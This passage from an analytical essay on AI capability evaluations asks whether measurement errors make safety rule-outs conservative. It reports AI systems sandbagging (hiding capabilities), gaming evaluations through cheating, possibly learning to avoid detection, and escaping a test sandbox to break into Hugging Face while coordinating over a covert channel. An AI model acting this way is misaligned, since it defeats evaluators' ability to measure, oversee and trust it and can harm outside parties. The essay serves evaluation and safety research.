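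These models make gpt-oss-120b's worst case less important, since an attacker would now start with something better, but they do not show that OpenAI was wrong about it. They expose a weakness in judging each release against the models already available. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High without any single one being a clear step up, and each developer could truthfully say that its model added little. AISI stresses that nobody can reverse such a release, so an error in any of these judgements is permanent.

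### Recovering capabilities that researchers have hidden

Evaluators do not know an ordinary model's full capability, so they cannot tell how much of it fine-tuning has elicited. To test this, researchers can hide a known capability and try to recover it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

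On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the capability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used. When good examples were unavailable, reinforcement learning often worked, as long as the researchers could recognise a good answer.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on models of this kind. Fine-tuning worked, and so did prompting in some cases, but steering, which alters the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer, failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, then found a form of steering that succeeds. Earlier attempts had moved an internal value in the right direction, whereas theirs set it to the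 level it takes when the model answers honestly. The ability stayed hidden until the value crossed a threshold, which explains why just moving it in the right direction could fail.

On eleven password-locked models, the new method recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. But it recovered only 44 per cent on a model based on Gemma-2-9B that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and it failed on models with an additional defence that disrupts their internal processing. It also requires a few examples of the model answering honestly. Still, a method that had failed in 2025 worked a year later, and evaluators must allow for this kind of improvement.

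Taylor and colleagues tested evaluators as well as methods. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed abilities, and a second team had to identify which ones. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Yet training on a single correct example of the task fully restored the performance of both models that concealed abilities. The evaluators missed one of them because they ran out of time to set up training for tasks that involved tools. The researchers later confirmed that this training would have worked.

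Many developers rely on a version of the model without refusals when they test for dangerous capabilities. Such a version deals with open refusals, but in this experiment, training the models not to refuse recovered none of the ability they had learned to conceal. Examples from a different task also failed to recover the ability when a model concealed it on only one kind of task.

Fine-tuning can also overestimate what a model was hiding. For one of the two models, the password raised the score by 13 percentage points and training raised it by about 35, so some of the increase from training was presumably new learning. That error is conservative when evaluators are trying to rule out a capability. They only need to know that the model stays below the threshold after the training, not whether it was hiding anything.

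Reinforcement learning is a weaker check than supervised fine-tuning, because it can only strengthen good attempts that the model makes. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained a model to avoid such attempts on certain coding problems. The model normally passed about 65 per cent of the checks on its code, but only about 20 per cent when a particular cue was present. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure in the most strongly trained version. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored full performance after about 100 steps.

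This result bears on OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The model's biology scores rose with that training, but its cybersecurity scores barely changed. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, which did not help. That makes concealment a less likely explanation for the low cybersecurity scores.

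Good examples to train on may not exist for the most worrying capabilities. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used much weaker models as teachers. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered the hidden performance, though neither was reliable alone. The combination worked only if the model could not distinguish training from later use.

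In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* still described supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. The experiments support using it to uncover suppressed abilities. They give weaker support for an upper bound on what a model can do, because in each case the researchers knew what they had hidden, and a person or another model could demonstrate at least part of it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples does not measure what better tools or a very large training run would add. Training a model on human examples may even make it worse by teaching it to work like people. In one set of research-engineering tasks, according to Redwood Research, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

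### No successes in 50 trials

Chance would remain a problem even if the elicitation were perfect. Suppose a model fails all of 50 independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 per cent.

At a success rate of 5.8 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because the probability that they all fail is (1 − 0.058)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.25 per cent. Fifty failures in a row are therefore compatible with near-certain success for someone who can try 100 times. To show with the same confidence that an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, evaluators would need about 5,800 trials with no successes.

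The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75 per cent of their hardest hacking exercises would take 367 attempts per problem. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably alert the defenders of a live system. Repeating laboratory work takes time and materials. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success, which is easier when a program either runs or does not.

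Trials are often less independent than the formula assumes. If evaluators run ten tasks five times each, and a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, they have closer to 10 independent trials than 50. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is then about 26 per cent. The formula also covers only the conditions of the test, so if the prompt was poor, 5.8 per cent is a bound only on how often the model succeeds with that prompt.

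*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, turns this reasoning into a formal test. Evaluators choose the highest success rate they would accept, then check whether the number of successes is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below it. For a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, they need at least 299 trials without a success. Testing for several capabilities raises that number, since each test is another chance to declare a dangerous model safe. With ten capabilities and the simplest correction, each capability needs 528 trials.

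Evaluators can run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this saves up to 40 per cent of the trials on average when the capability is absent. They also applied their test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning that the evaluators had run too few trials to support the accompanying safety claims.

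## Contamination and cheating: when scores are too high

Contamination and cheating usually make a model look more capable than it is, whereas weak elicitation and too few trials can make a dangerous model look safe. The a fortiori argument is therefore strongest for contamination and cheating. If a model saw the answers to a test during training and still scored below the threshold, it would presumably have done no better without them, so its true capability is below the threshold too.

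METR used a similar argument when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and wanted to rule out that the model was concealing a large jump in ability. It noted that other benchmarks also showed only a modest improvement. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that METR expected to be very similar to tasks in the model's training. Training on similar tasks should have helped the model score well, so the modest improvement was good evidence against a large jump in ability.

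The argument works only if exposure never lowers a score. Let *c* be the share of questions the model has seen, *m* its success rate on those, and *a* its success rate on questions it has not seen, which is its true level. The score is then

*S* = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*a*,

and it is at least as high as *a* only if *m* is at least as high as *a*. Suppose the model has seen 30 per cent of the questions, the threshold is 60 per cent and the score is 55. If the model gets 90 per cent of the familiar questions right, its true level is 40. But if it recognises the familiar questions as part of a weapons test and refuses most of them, so that it gets only 20 per cent right, its true level is 70. The same score, with the same amount of contamination, can come from a model well below the threshold or from one above it.

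This could also happen without a refusal, if the model has memorised a mistake in a published answer key or the answer to an older version of a question. Evaluators who know which questions the model has seen can score those separately from the rest. The comparison shows whether exposure helped, provided that the two sets are equally difficult. Outside evaluators rarely have access to the training data, so they often have to guess which questions the model has seen.

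Exposure to similar questions is harder to classify. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Each task therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the success rate there, and a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar tasks. This would be a serious problem for anyone using the chart to compare companies. For a rule-out, the inflated score looks conservative, but only to the extent that the training taught the model nothing of general use. If training raised the score by 10 points and 8 of them reflect skill the model can apply elsewhere, the score overstates its ability by only 2 points.

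### Discounting and dismissing a high score

Assessors also have to leave the inflated score as it is. Suppose a model scores 65 against a threshold of 60, and the assessors subtract 10 points for contamination to reach 55. Their conclusion depends on the size of the discount. If contamination added only 3 points, the true level is 62 and the model is past the threshold. Overestimating contamination is dangerous only when assessors subtract it from the score. They also cannot subtract the 10 points and then call the remaining 55 conservative because the test was contaminated, since that counts the same error twice.

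Assessors may dismiss a contaminated test rather than discount its scores. That can be reasonable, because a high score on memorised questions proves little. It becomes a problem when they dismiss only the high scores. Suppose contamination adds 10 points to the scores of four models whose true levels are 40, 48, 55 and 65, so they score 50, 58, 65 and 75. The assessors correctly clear the first two and dismiss the other two results as contaminated. The published record then shows two passes and no warning about the fourth model, which really is over the threshold.

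Both passes are still valid, but the test does not clear the other two models. They need a clean test, and until they have had one, the assessors have not ruled the capability out.

### Reading about a behaviour test

Exposure to a behaviour test tends to make the result more reassuring, because a model that has read about a test for blackmail can learn what the researchers hope to see. Even if the model hasn't seen the test itself, it may learn enough from an article explaining that researchers give an AI system control of a company's email and watch for threats.

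METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios from a public set called Agentic Misalignment, which give a model the chance to blackmail someone, leak information or let an executive die. It did none of these things in 30 runs. If the runs were independent, the rate of such behaviour in these scenarios is below about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the result would be much weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere if the model had learned to recognise the scenarios, and each new generation of models can be trained on more text about them.

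METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To judge whether these models would attempt something harmful, METR put little weight on benchmarks of behaviour and drew instead on real incidents, the companies' own adversarial testing and the incentives that training creates.

Training a model to stop misbehaving in ways that evaluators have already noticed may cause a similar problem. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

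Exposure can also have the opposite effect if a model imitates the badly behaved AI systems it has read about. A developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a model, one with the descriptions and one without, and comparing them in scenarios that neither has seen. Without such an experiment, an assessor has little basis for saying whether contamination raised or lowered the result.

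### Scoring cheating both ways

A model can also get an undeserved success by cheating during the test. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR was already reporting increasingly clear examples in June 2025.

When a model cheats on some runs, evaluators cannot know what it would have scored if it had followed the rules. Counting all of those runs as failures gives a lower bound on that score, and counting them all as successes gives an upper bound.

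Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It succeeds honestly in 30, passes by cheating in 30 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 60 per cent if it counts as success. If the threshold is 70 per cent, both rates are below it, and the assessors can rule the capability out without deciding how to treat the cheating. If the threshold is 25 per cent, both are above it, and they can rule the capability in. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the result supports neither conclusion.

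A model may also try to cheat and fail, and both methods count such a run as a failure. If 10 of the 40 failures were like this, and the model could have solved those tasks honestly, its honest success rate might have been as high as 70 per cent. A complete upper bound therefore has to count every run with attempted cheating as a success, whether or not the cheating worked. METR rescores only the runs in which cheating made the model appear to succeed, so its generous figure doesn't account for failed attempts.

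The generous figure has the advantage of not depending on reviewers to catch successful cheats. Missing a cheat makes the strict figure too high, and wrongly accusing a model of cheating makes it too low, but neither mistake changes the generous figure, which counts the attempt as a success either way. For a rule-out, mistakes by the reviewers or by an automated monitor therefore matter only if the assessors rely on the strict figure.

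### From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizons show how quickly the gap between the two figures can grow.

| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating counted as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 50 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | about 5.7 h | about 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 11.3 h | over 270 h | over 23 |

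An automated monitor checked 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating and flagged 27. Human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14, or about 4 per cent of all the runs. The monitor had caught 95 per cent of known cases of cheating by other models. If it did equally well here, it missed about one case, but it may have missed more, because the known cases were ones that somebody had already noticed.

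How METR treated those 14 runs did not change its conclusion. Counting them as successes raised the top of the confidence interval from about 6 hours to about 10, still well short of the 20 hours that METR had judged too low for either danger. METR also checked that its tasks were hard enough to register a better model, because a generous score is an upper bound only if the test leaves room for a higher one. It combined the best result that any agent had achieved on each task into an imaginary agent, which had a time horizon of about 10 hours. METR warned that picking the luckiest result on each task biases this figure upward, but 3 hours 50 minutes was far below it.

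The GPT-5.4 figures are less certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR added an estimate for the model on 10 April 2026. The table's two figures come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article that attributes them to an unnamed observer. The article also describes the time horizon as the length of time a model can work on its own, a misreading that METR's page explicitly corrects. The figures fit the pattern, but the evidence for a widening gap comes mainly from the other two models.

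The method stopped working with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software set-up. The strict estimate alone had a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, and the generous one was over 23 times as high. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. A gap that large casts doubt on the measurement itself, so it isn't enough to conclude that the true value lies somewhere in between.

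METR also tried leaving the cheating runs out, which gave an estimate of 71 hours with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Dropping the runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. A model may cheat mostly on tasks it cannot solve, in which case dropping those runs overstates its ability. Because the model had cheated on many of the longest tasks, dropping the runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones.

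Cheating on long tasks has a large effect on scores because there are few such tasks and they determine where the fitted curve ends. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary of METR's report, says at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure is not comparable with the 4 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also covered failed runs and shorter tasks. The 16 per cent figure does suggest that stronger models are harder to score because they reach the long tasks on which cheating is common.

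The independence premise fails here. The ambiguity about cheating was small enough to ignore in November 2025 but had overwhelmed the measurement by June 2026. An assessor who inferred from the earlier model that cheating "doesn't change the conclusion" would have been wrong about the later one.

Scoring both ways doesn't correct other errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person, if as large as the typical difference between people, would change every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR suspects that the horizons are instead too long, because its contractors know less about a task than a professional would and so take longer. Even multiplied by 2.3, the generous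 figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be about 9 hours, so its rule-out had enough margin for this error as well, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rule-out had no margin for either error.

### After the upper bound fails

Once the generous score passes the threshold, the a fortiori argument no longer works. The assessors can still argue that the model would have failed most of the tasks on which it cheated, but they have to estimate how many it would have failed. The most direct way to find out is to close the loophole and run the tasks again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

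For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR fell back on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to rule out fully automated AI research. This evidence makes the conclusion plausible, but it differs in kind from the evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR's own measurement provided a bound. The trend predicts Sol's capabilities only if Sol follows it, and the developer chose which scores to share. Even for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that the measurement was not misleading.

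METR's public record shows how estimates can go missing just as results become alarming. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its policy is to publish an estimate for a public model once it has one it can stand behind. This is sensible, but METR is least likely to get such an estimate for models that cheat more or exceed the range of the tasks. The chart's list of recent models without a time horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip models, so a missing estimate does not by itself indicate danger. Still, the published estimates underrepresent the models that were hardest to bound.

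After its hardest tasks failed to bound Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to verify, based partly on an Anthropic questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure. These judgements are reasonable given the evidence, but an assessor can no longer claim that errors only make them more conservative.

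### When cheating is the dangerous capability

Scoring a cheat as a failure makes sense if the cheat needed no relevant skill. A model that finds the answers to a biology test in an unprotected file hasn't shown that it knows any biology. But on a hacking test, a model may have to hack something to cheat, which would demonstrate some of the skill being tested.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, got out of an isolated environment during an internal test of cyber capabilities. The models reached the internet, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained solutions to the test from a production database. To measure the most that the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the safeguards it uses in its products.

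Under the usual rule, the runs that used those solutions would count as failures. A model could then get a low score on a hacking test because it had broken into a real company instead of completing the exercise. Counting the runs as successes would be more accurate but would still understate the danger, since a real intrusion is stronger evidence of it than success on an exercise. Neither score is therefore an upper bound on how dangerous the models are. The intrusion refutes any claim that these models, working together and without safeguards, could not compromise a well-defended company's systems.

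OpenAI drew a similar lesson, saying the incident implied that capabilities seen in tests also apply in the real world. The incident does not show what each model could have done alone, because OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of models. It also does not show what a customer could have got from GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on. METR's conclusion from the previous month was about automating AI research, so the incident does not contradict it.

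Whether cheating counts as evidence of danger depends on which danger the assessors want to rule out. METR considered both whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could automate research and whether it could escape. An agent that fakes its results is of limited use to a research laboratory, so there is a good case for scoring cheating as failure when assessing whether it could automate research. Cheating is more worrying when assessing whether the agent could escape, because escaping would require it to get round restrictions. An assessor who scored those runs as zero would discard some of the best evidence available.

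Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical accounts of the attack in August. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, there had been a warning weeks before the attack, when models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared computer systems to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI discovered the coordination when it caused an outage, fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the attack.

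## Judge errors and why their direction can reverse

METR had to decide whether a cheating run counted as a success. When a test asks for free-text answers, such as a laboratory protocol, a judge has to make a similar decision about every output. The judge may be a human expert, but evaluators often use a language model because it is faster and cheaper. Either can accept a failure, which raises the score, or reject a success, which lowers it.

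Two numbers describe how well a judge does. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that it accepts, and specificity is the share of true failures that it rejects. On average, the judge will report a success rate of

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The first term covers the successes that the judge accepts, and the second covers the failures that it accepts by mistake. The observed rate equals the true rate when the wrongly accepted failures exactly replace the wrongly rejected successes:

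(1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) = (1 − sensitivity) × true rate.

Solving for the true rate gives the crossover point:

crossover = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same crossover point in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A judge that makes both kinds of mistake over-counts successes when the true success rate is below that point and under-counts them when it is above.

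A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has a crossover of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent. The table shows its average results on 1,000 outputs from models of different ability.

| True success rate | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes wrongly rejected | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 10 | 8.75% |
| 10% | 45 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| 33% | 33.5 | 66 | 29.75% |
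| 50% | 25 | 100 | 42.5% |

If the threshold is 30 per cent, the model with a true rate of 33 per cent scores 29.75 per cent and passes. An assessor who had tried the judge on models with true rates of 5 and 10 per cent would have correctly found that it over-counted successes. The judge's error rates are the same in each case, but the stronger model produces more successes that the judge can wrongly reject and fewer failures that it can wrongly accept.

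Here, only models with true rates between 30 and 33.3 per cent pass by mistake. If the judge missed half of all successes (a sensitivity of 0.50) and had the same specificity, a model with a true rate as high as 55 per cent could still score below 30 per cent.

Before calling a judge's errors conservative, assessors should therefore compare the crossover with the threshold. If the threshold is below the crossover and the judge does better than guessing, any model that has reached the threshold will on average score above it. With a threshold of 15 per cent, the judge in the table would be safe to use, since a model exactly at the threshold would score 16.25 per cent.

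### What a check on weak models misses

The crossover depends on sensitivity, which assessors can measure only on true successes, and weak models produce very few of those. If a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a sample of 200 outputs contains about 10 successes and 190 failures. Assessors can then estimate well how often the judge accepts failures, but they have too few successes to estimate precisely how often it rejects them.

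Even if the judge accepted all 10 successes, it might reject up to 26 per cent of successes in general, by the same 95 per cent calculation that applies to a model that fails every trial. With a specificity of 0.95, that rejection rate would put the crossover at 16 per cent, so the assessors could not rule out that the judge under-counts at a threshold of 30 per cent.

Evaluators could ask experts to write correct answers, or use correct answers from a stronger model. Either would give a better estimate of the judge's sensitivity, provided the judge grades those answers as it would grade the new model's.

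### The same claim in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about a similar claim. Their studies often misrecord who was exposed to something, such as a chemical or a diet. If these errors are equally likely for people who fell ill and people who did not, they make the exposed and unexposed groups look more alike, so on average the measured effect shrinks towards no effect. Many researchers have therefore concluded that the true effect must be at least as strong as the one they measured.

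Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, trace this misreading to at least 1958, when a study of circumcision and cervical cancer applied the rule to a single hypothetical result. People still make this argument. In response to the objection that imprecise urine tests exaggerate fluoride's effect, *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* says that random errors typically weaken an association, so the true one may be stronger. The word "may" is appropriately careful, because the rule doesn't support a much stronger claim.

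One exception arises when exposure has more than two levels. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, gave examples in which random errors exaggerated the effect at an intermediate level or reversed the trend from low exposure to high. For an example of the exaggeration, suppose the risk of a disease is 1 per cent with no exposure, 1.5 per cent with low exposure and 6 per cent with high exposure, and there are 1,000 people at each level. If the records put 30 per cent of the highly exposed people in the low group, whether or not they are ill, that group will have 33 cases among 1,300 people, or about 2.5 per cent. Low exposure will then seem to multiply the risk by 2.5 instead of 1.5.

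An uplift trial with three groups could have the same problem. If some people assigned to an old model secretly used the new one, the old model would look more helpful than it is, and the new model's improvement over it would look smaller.

Jurek and colleagues mainly argued that the rule describes an average over many repetitions of a study, whereas researchers have the result of only one. They simulated a study of 10,000 people, half of them exposed, in which exposure raised the risk of disease from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The records gave the correct exposure status for 80 per cent of each group. The average estimated risk ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.28, as the rule predicts, but 19 per cent of individual studies still overestimated the true effect. When the disease was ten times as common, chance mattered less and almost no studies overestimated the effect.

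A small average bias is an especially poor guide to the direction of error in a single result. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, simulated 500 studies in which the records missed 5 per cent of exposed people and had no other errors. The missed exposures barely changed the average estimate, but in 46 per cent of the studies they made the measured effect larger than it would have been with perfect records.

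A test of an AI model is also a single study, so it can understate the model's rate even if the judge overstates it on average. The judge in the table reports an average of 12.5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent, but on a test with only 50 independent outputs, it would report less than 10 per cent about 23 per cent of the time.

The rule also requires the errors to be equally likely in both groups, and small departures from this can break it. In one of Whitcomb and Naimi's examples, exposure doubles the risk. If the records correctly identify 90 per cent of exposed people among both the ill and the healthy, the measured ratio is 1.83. If they identify 92 per cent of exposed people among the ill and 87 per cent among the healthy, it is 2.04, so a gap of five percentage points turns an underestimate into a slight overestimate. Real gaps can occur even with a simple question. *Exposure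 misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* found that self-reports of being vegetarian had a sensitivity of only 32 per cent, and that the errors differed between people with and without the health outcomes.

According to *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, errors that weaken an effect in a study of individuals can strengthen it in a study that compares whole groups. For example, 20 per cent of people might be exposed in one region and 60 per cent in another. If the records are correct for 80 per cent of the exposed and 80 per cent of the unexposed, they will show 32 and 56 per cent. The recorded difference in exposure is smaller than the real one, but the difference in disease rates is unchanged, so the exposure looks about 1.7 times as harmful as it is.

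The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* still gives the rule but adds "with some exceptions". Jurek and colleagues wanted researchers to go further and calculate the effect of their errors. Where that was impossible, they preferred a cautious description of the results to "unfounded judgments that biases are small or errors are in a known direction".

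### Judges that overstated jailbreaks

Much of the evidence on language-model judges comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In 2024, most automatic judges made jailbreaks look more effective than they were. An earlier paper had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43 per cent of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and found that the full answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

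They then compared automatic judges with people on 1,361 responses, scored from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. A judge that just looked for refusal phrases scored the responses 0.48 too high on average, and four other judges scored them between 0.15 and 0.35 too high. These judges tended to give higher scores when a model was willing to answer, even if the answer was useless. Jailbreaks often produced such answers, because the prompts that best overcame a model's refusals also tended to make it less competent. OpenAI's moderation filter, by contrast, scored the responses 0.16 too low.

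The overstatement was conservative for the conclusion that a model resists jailbreaks, but it did not help a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refusal-phrase judge's ranking of jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it rated most effective tended to be the less harmful ones.

Souly and colleagues' own judge, which also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, had an average bias of only 0.01 because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. It gave harmless responses about 0.04 on average when they deserved 0. The published averages imply that about three-quarters of the responses in the sample were harmless, and that the judge scored the harmful responses about 0.07 too low. A smaller version of the judge scored the harmful responses about 0.2 too low. Either judge would probably understate the danger of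 a model that gave harmful answers more often.

Newer judges are better, but the direction of their errors still depends on the sample. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six newer judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The counts below follow from Mu's percentages.

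| Set of responses | Successes according to people | Failures JADES accepted | Successes JADES rejected | Successes according to JADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 responses, no refusals | 73 (22%) | 10 | 6 | 77 (23%) |
| 400 responses, some refusals | about 211 (53%) | 11 | 20 | about 202 (50%) |

JADES over-counted successes where they were rare and under-counted them where they were common. The differences are small enough for chance to explain, but they are what the formula predicts. On the first set, a less accurate judge called JailbreakBench accepted 30 failures and rejected 18 successes. Both counts are three times those for JADES, so the two judges have the same crossover, 32 per cent. A more accurate judge reduces the size of the error but may not change the success rate at which it reverses.

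Mu reports how often each judge counts failed attacks as successes, because that error inflates an attack's apparent success. This matters when a paper promotes a new jailbreak, but for a rule-out the dangerous error is counting successful attacks as failures, which understates the attack's success.

### Errors that depend on the model

The crossover formula assumes that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same across models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences even between two models of similar ability, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models answered exam questions with known answers. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives the results for one judge, Mistral Large.

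| Subject | Gemma 3: true accuracy | Gemma 3: judged | Qwen 2.5: true accuracy | Qwen 2.5: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 82.2% |
| Biology | 76.6% | 69.9% | 71.8% | 82.6% |
| Law | 33.4% | 72.3% | 30.8% | 69.8% |

In biology, the judge understated Gemma 3 and overstated Qwen 2.5, so it scored Qwen well above Gemma even though Qwen was the weaker model. The main reason was a difference in sensitivity, as the judge accepted about 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. Those rates put the crossover at about 98 per cent for Qwen and 72 per cent for Gemma. An assessor who had validated the judge on Qwen would have had good evidence that it overstated scores in biology, but would have been wrong to expect the same for Gemma.

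The direction can change with the subject too. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, overstated both models in law and understated both in engineering.

Fiedler's results do not explain why the judges treated the two models differently. Lee and colleagues mention that a response's length and style may influence a judge, and models differ in both. Confidence may also matter. Souly and colleagues base half of the score on how convincing an answer is, so a correct but heavily hedged answer could lose marks that a confident wrong one would get.

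In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma judge scored Gemma 3 about 10 points too low and Qwen about 6 points too high, although judges are commonly suspected of favouring models like themselves. One comparison can't settle whether judges have such a preference, but it shows that an assessor should not infer the direction of the error from the judge's model family.

All of this undermines the independence premise. Blind grading helps because the judge cannot favour a model by name, but the judge still sees each answer's length, style and tone.

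### Correcting the score with human labels

If assessors know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the model that scored 29.75 per cent, this gives a corrected score of (0.2975 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 33 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent threshold.

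Assessors have to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of outputs labelled by people, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 outputs, and people label another 100 successes and 100 failures. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95 per cent interval around the corrected 33 per cent runs from about 27 to 39 per cent. The correction has removed a false pass, but the assessors still cannot tell whether the model is above or below the threshold. Having the judge score more outputs would narrow the interval only a little, because about two-thirds of the variance comes from the 200 labels.

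Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough to improve on estimating the rate from the human labels alone, though a judge did on an easier benchmark.

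The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If a judge guesses, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which makes the formula's denominator zero. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's biology answers, the denominator was about 0.09, so the formula multiplied any error in the observed rate by more than 10, and the interval for the corrected accuracy ran from 0 to 100 per cent. The formula can also produce impossible rates, such as −2.7 per cent if the judge in the first table reported a success rate of 3 per cent.

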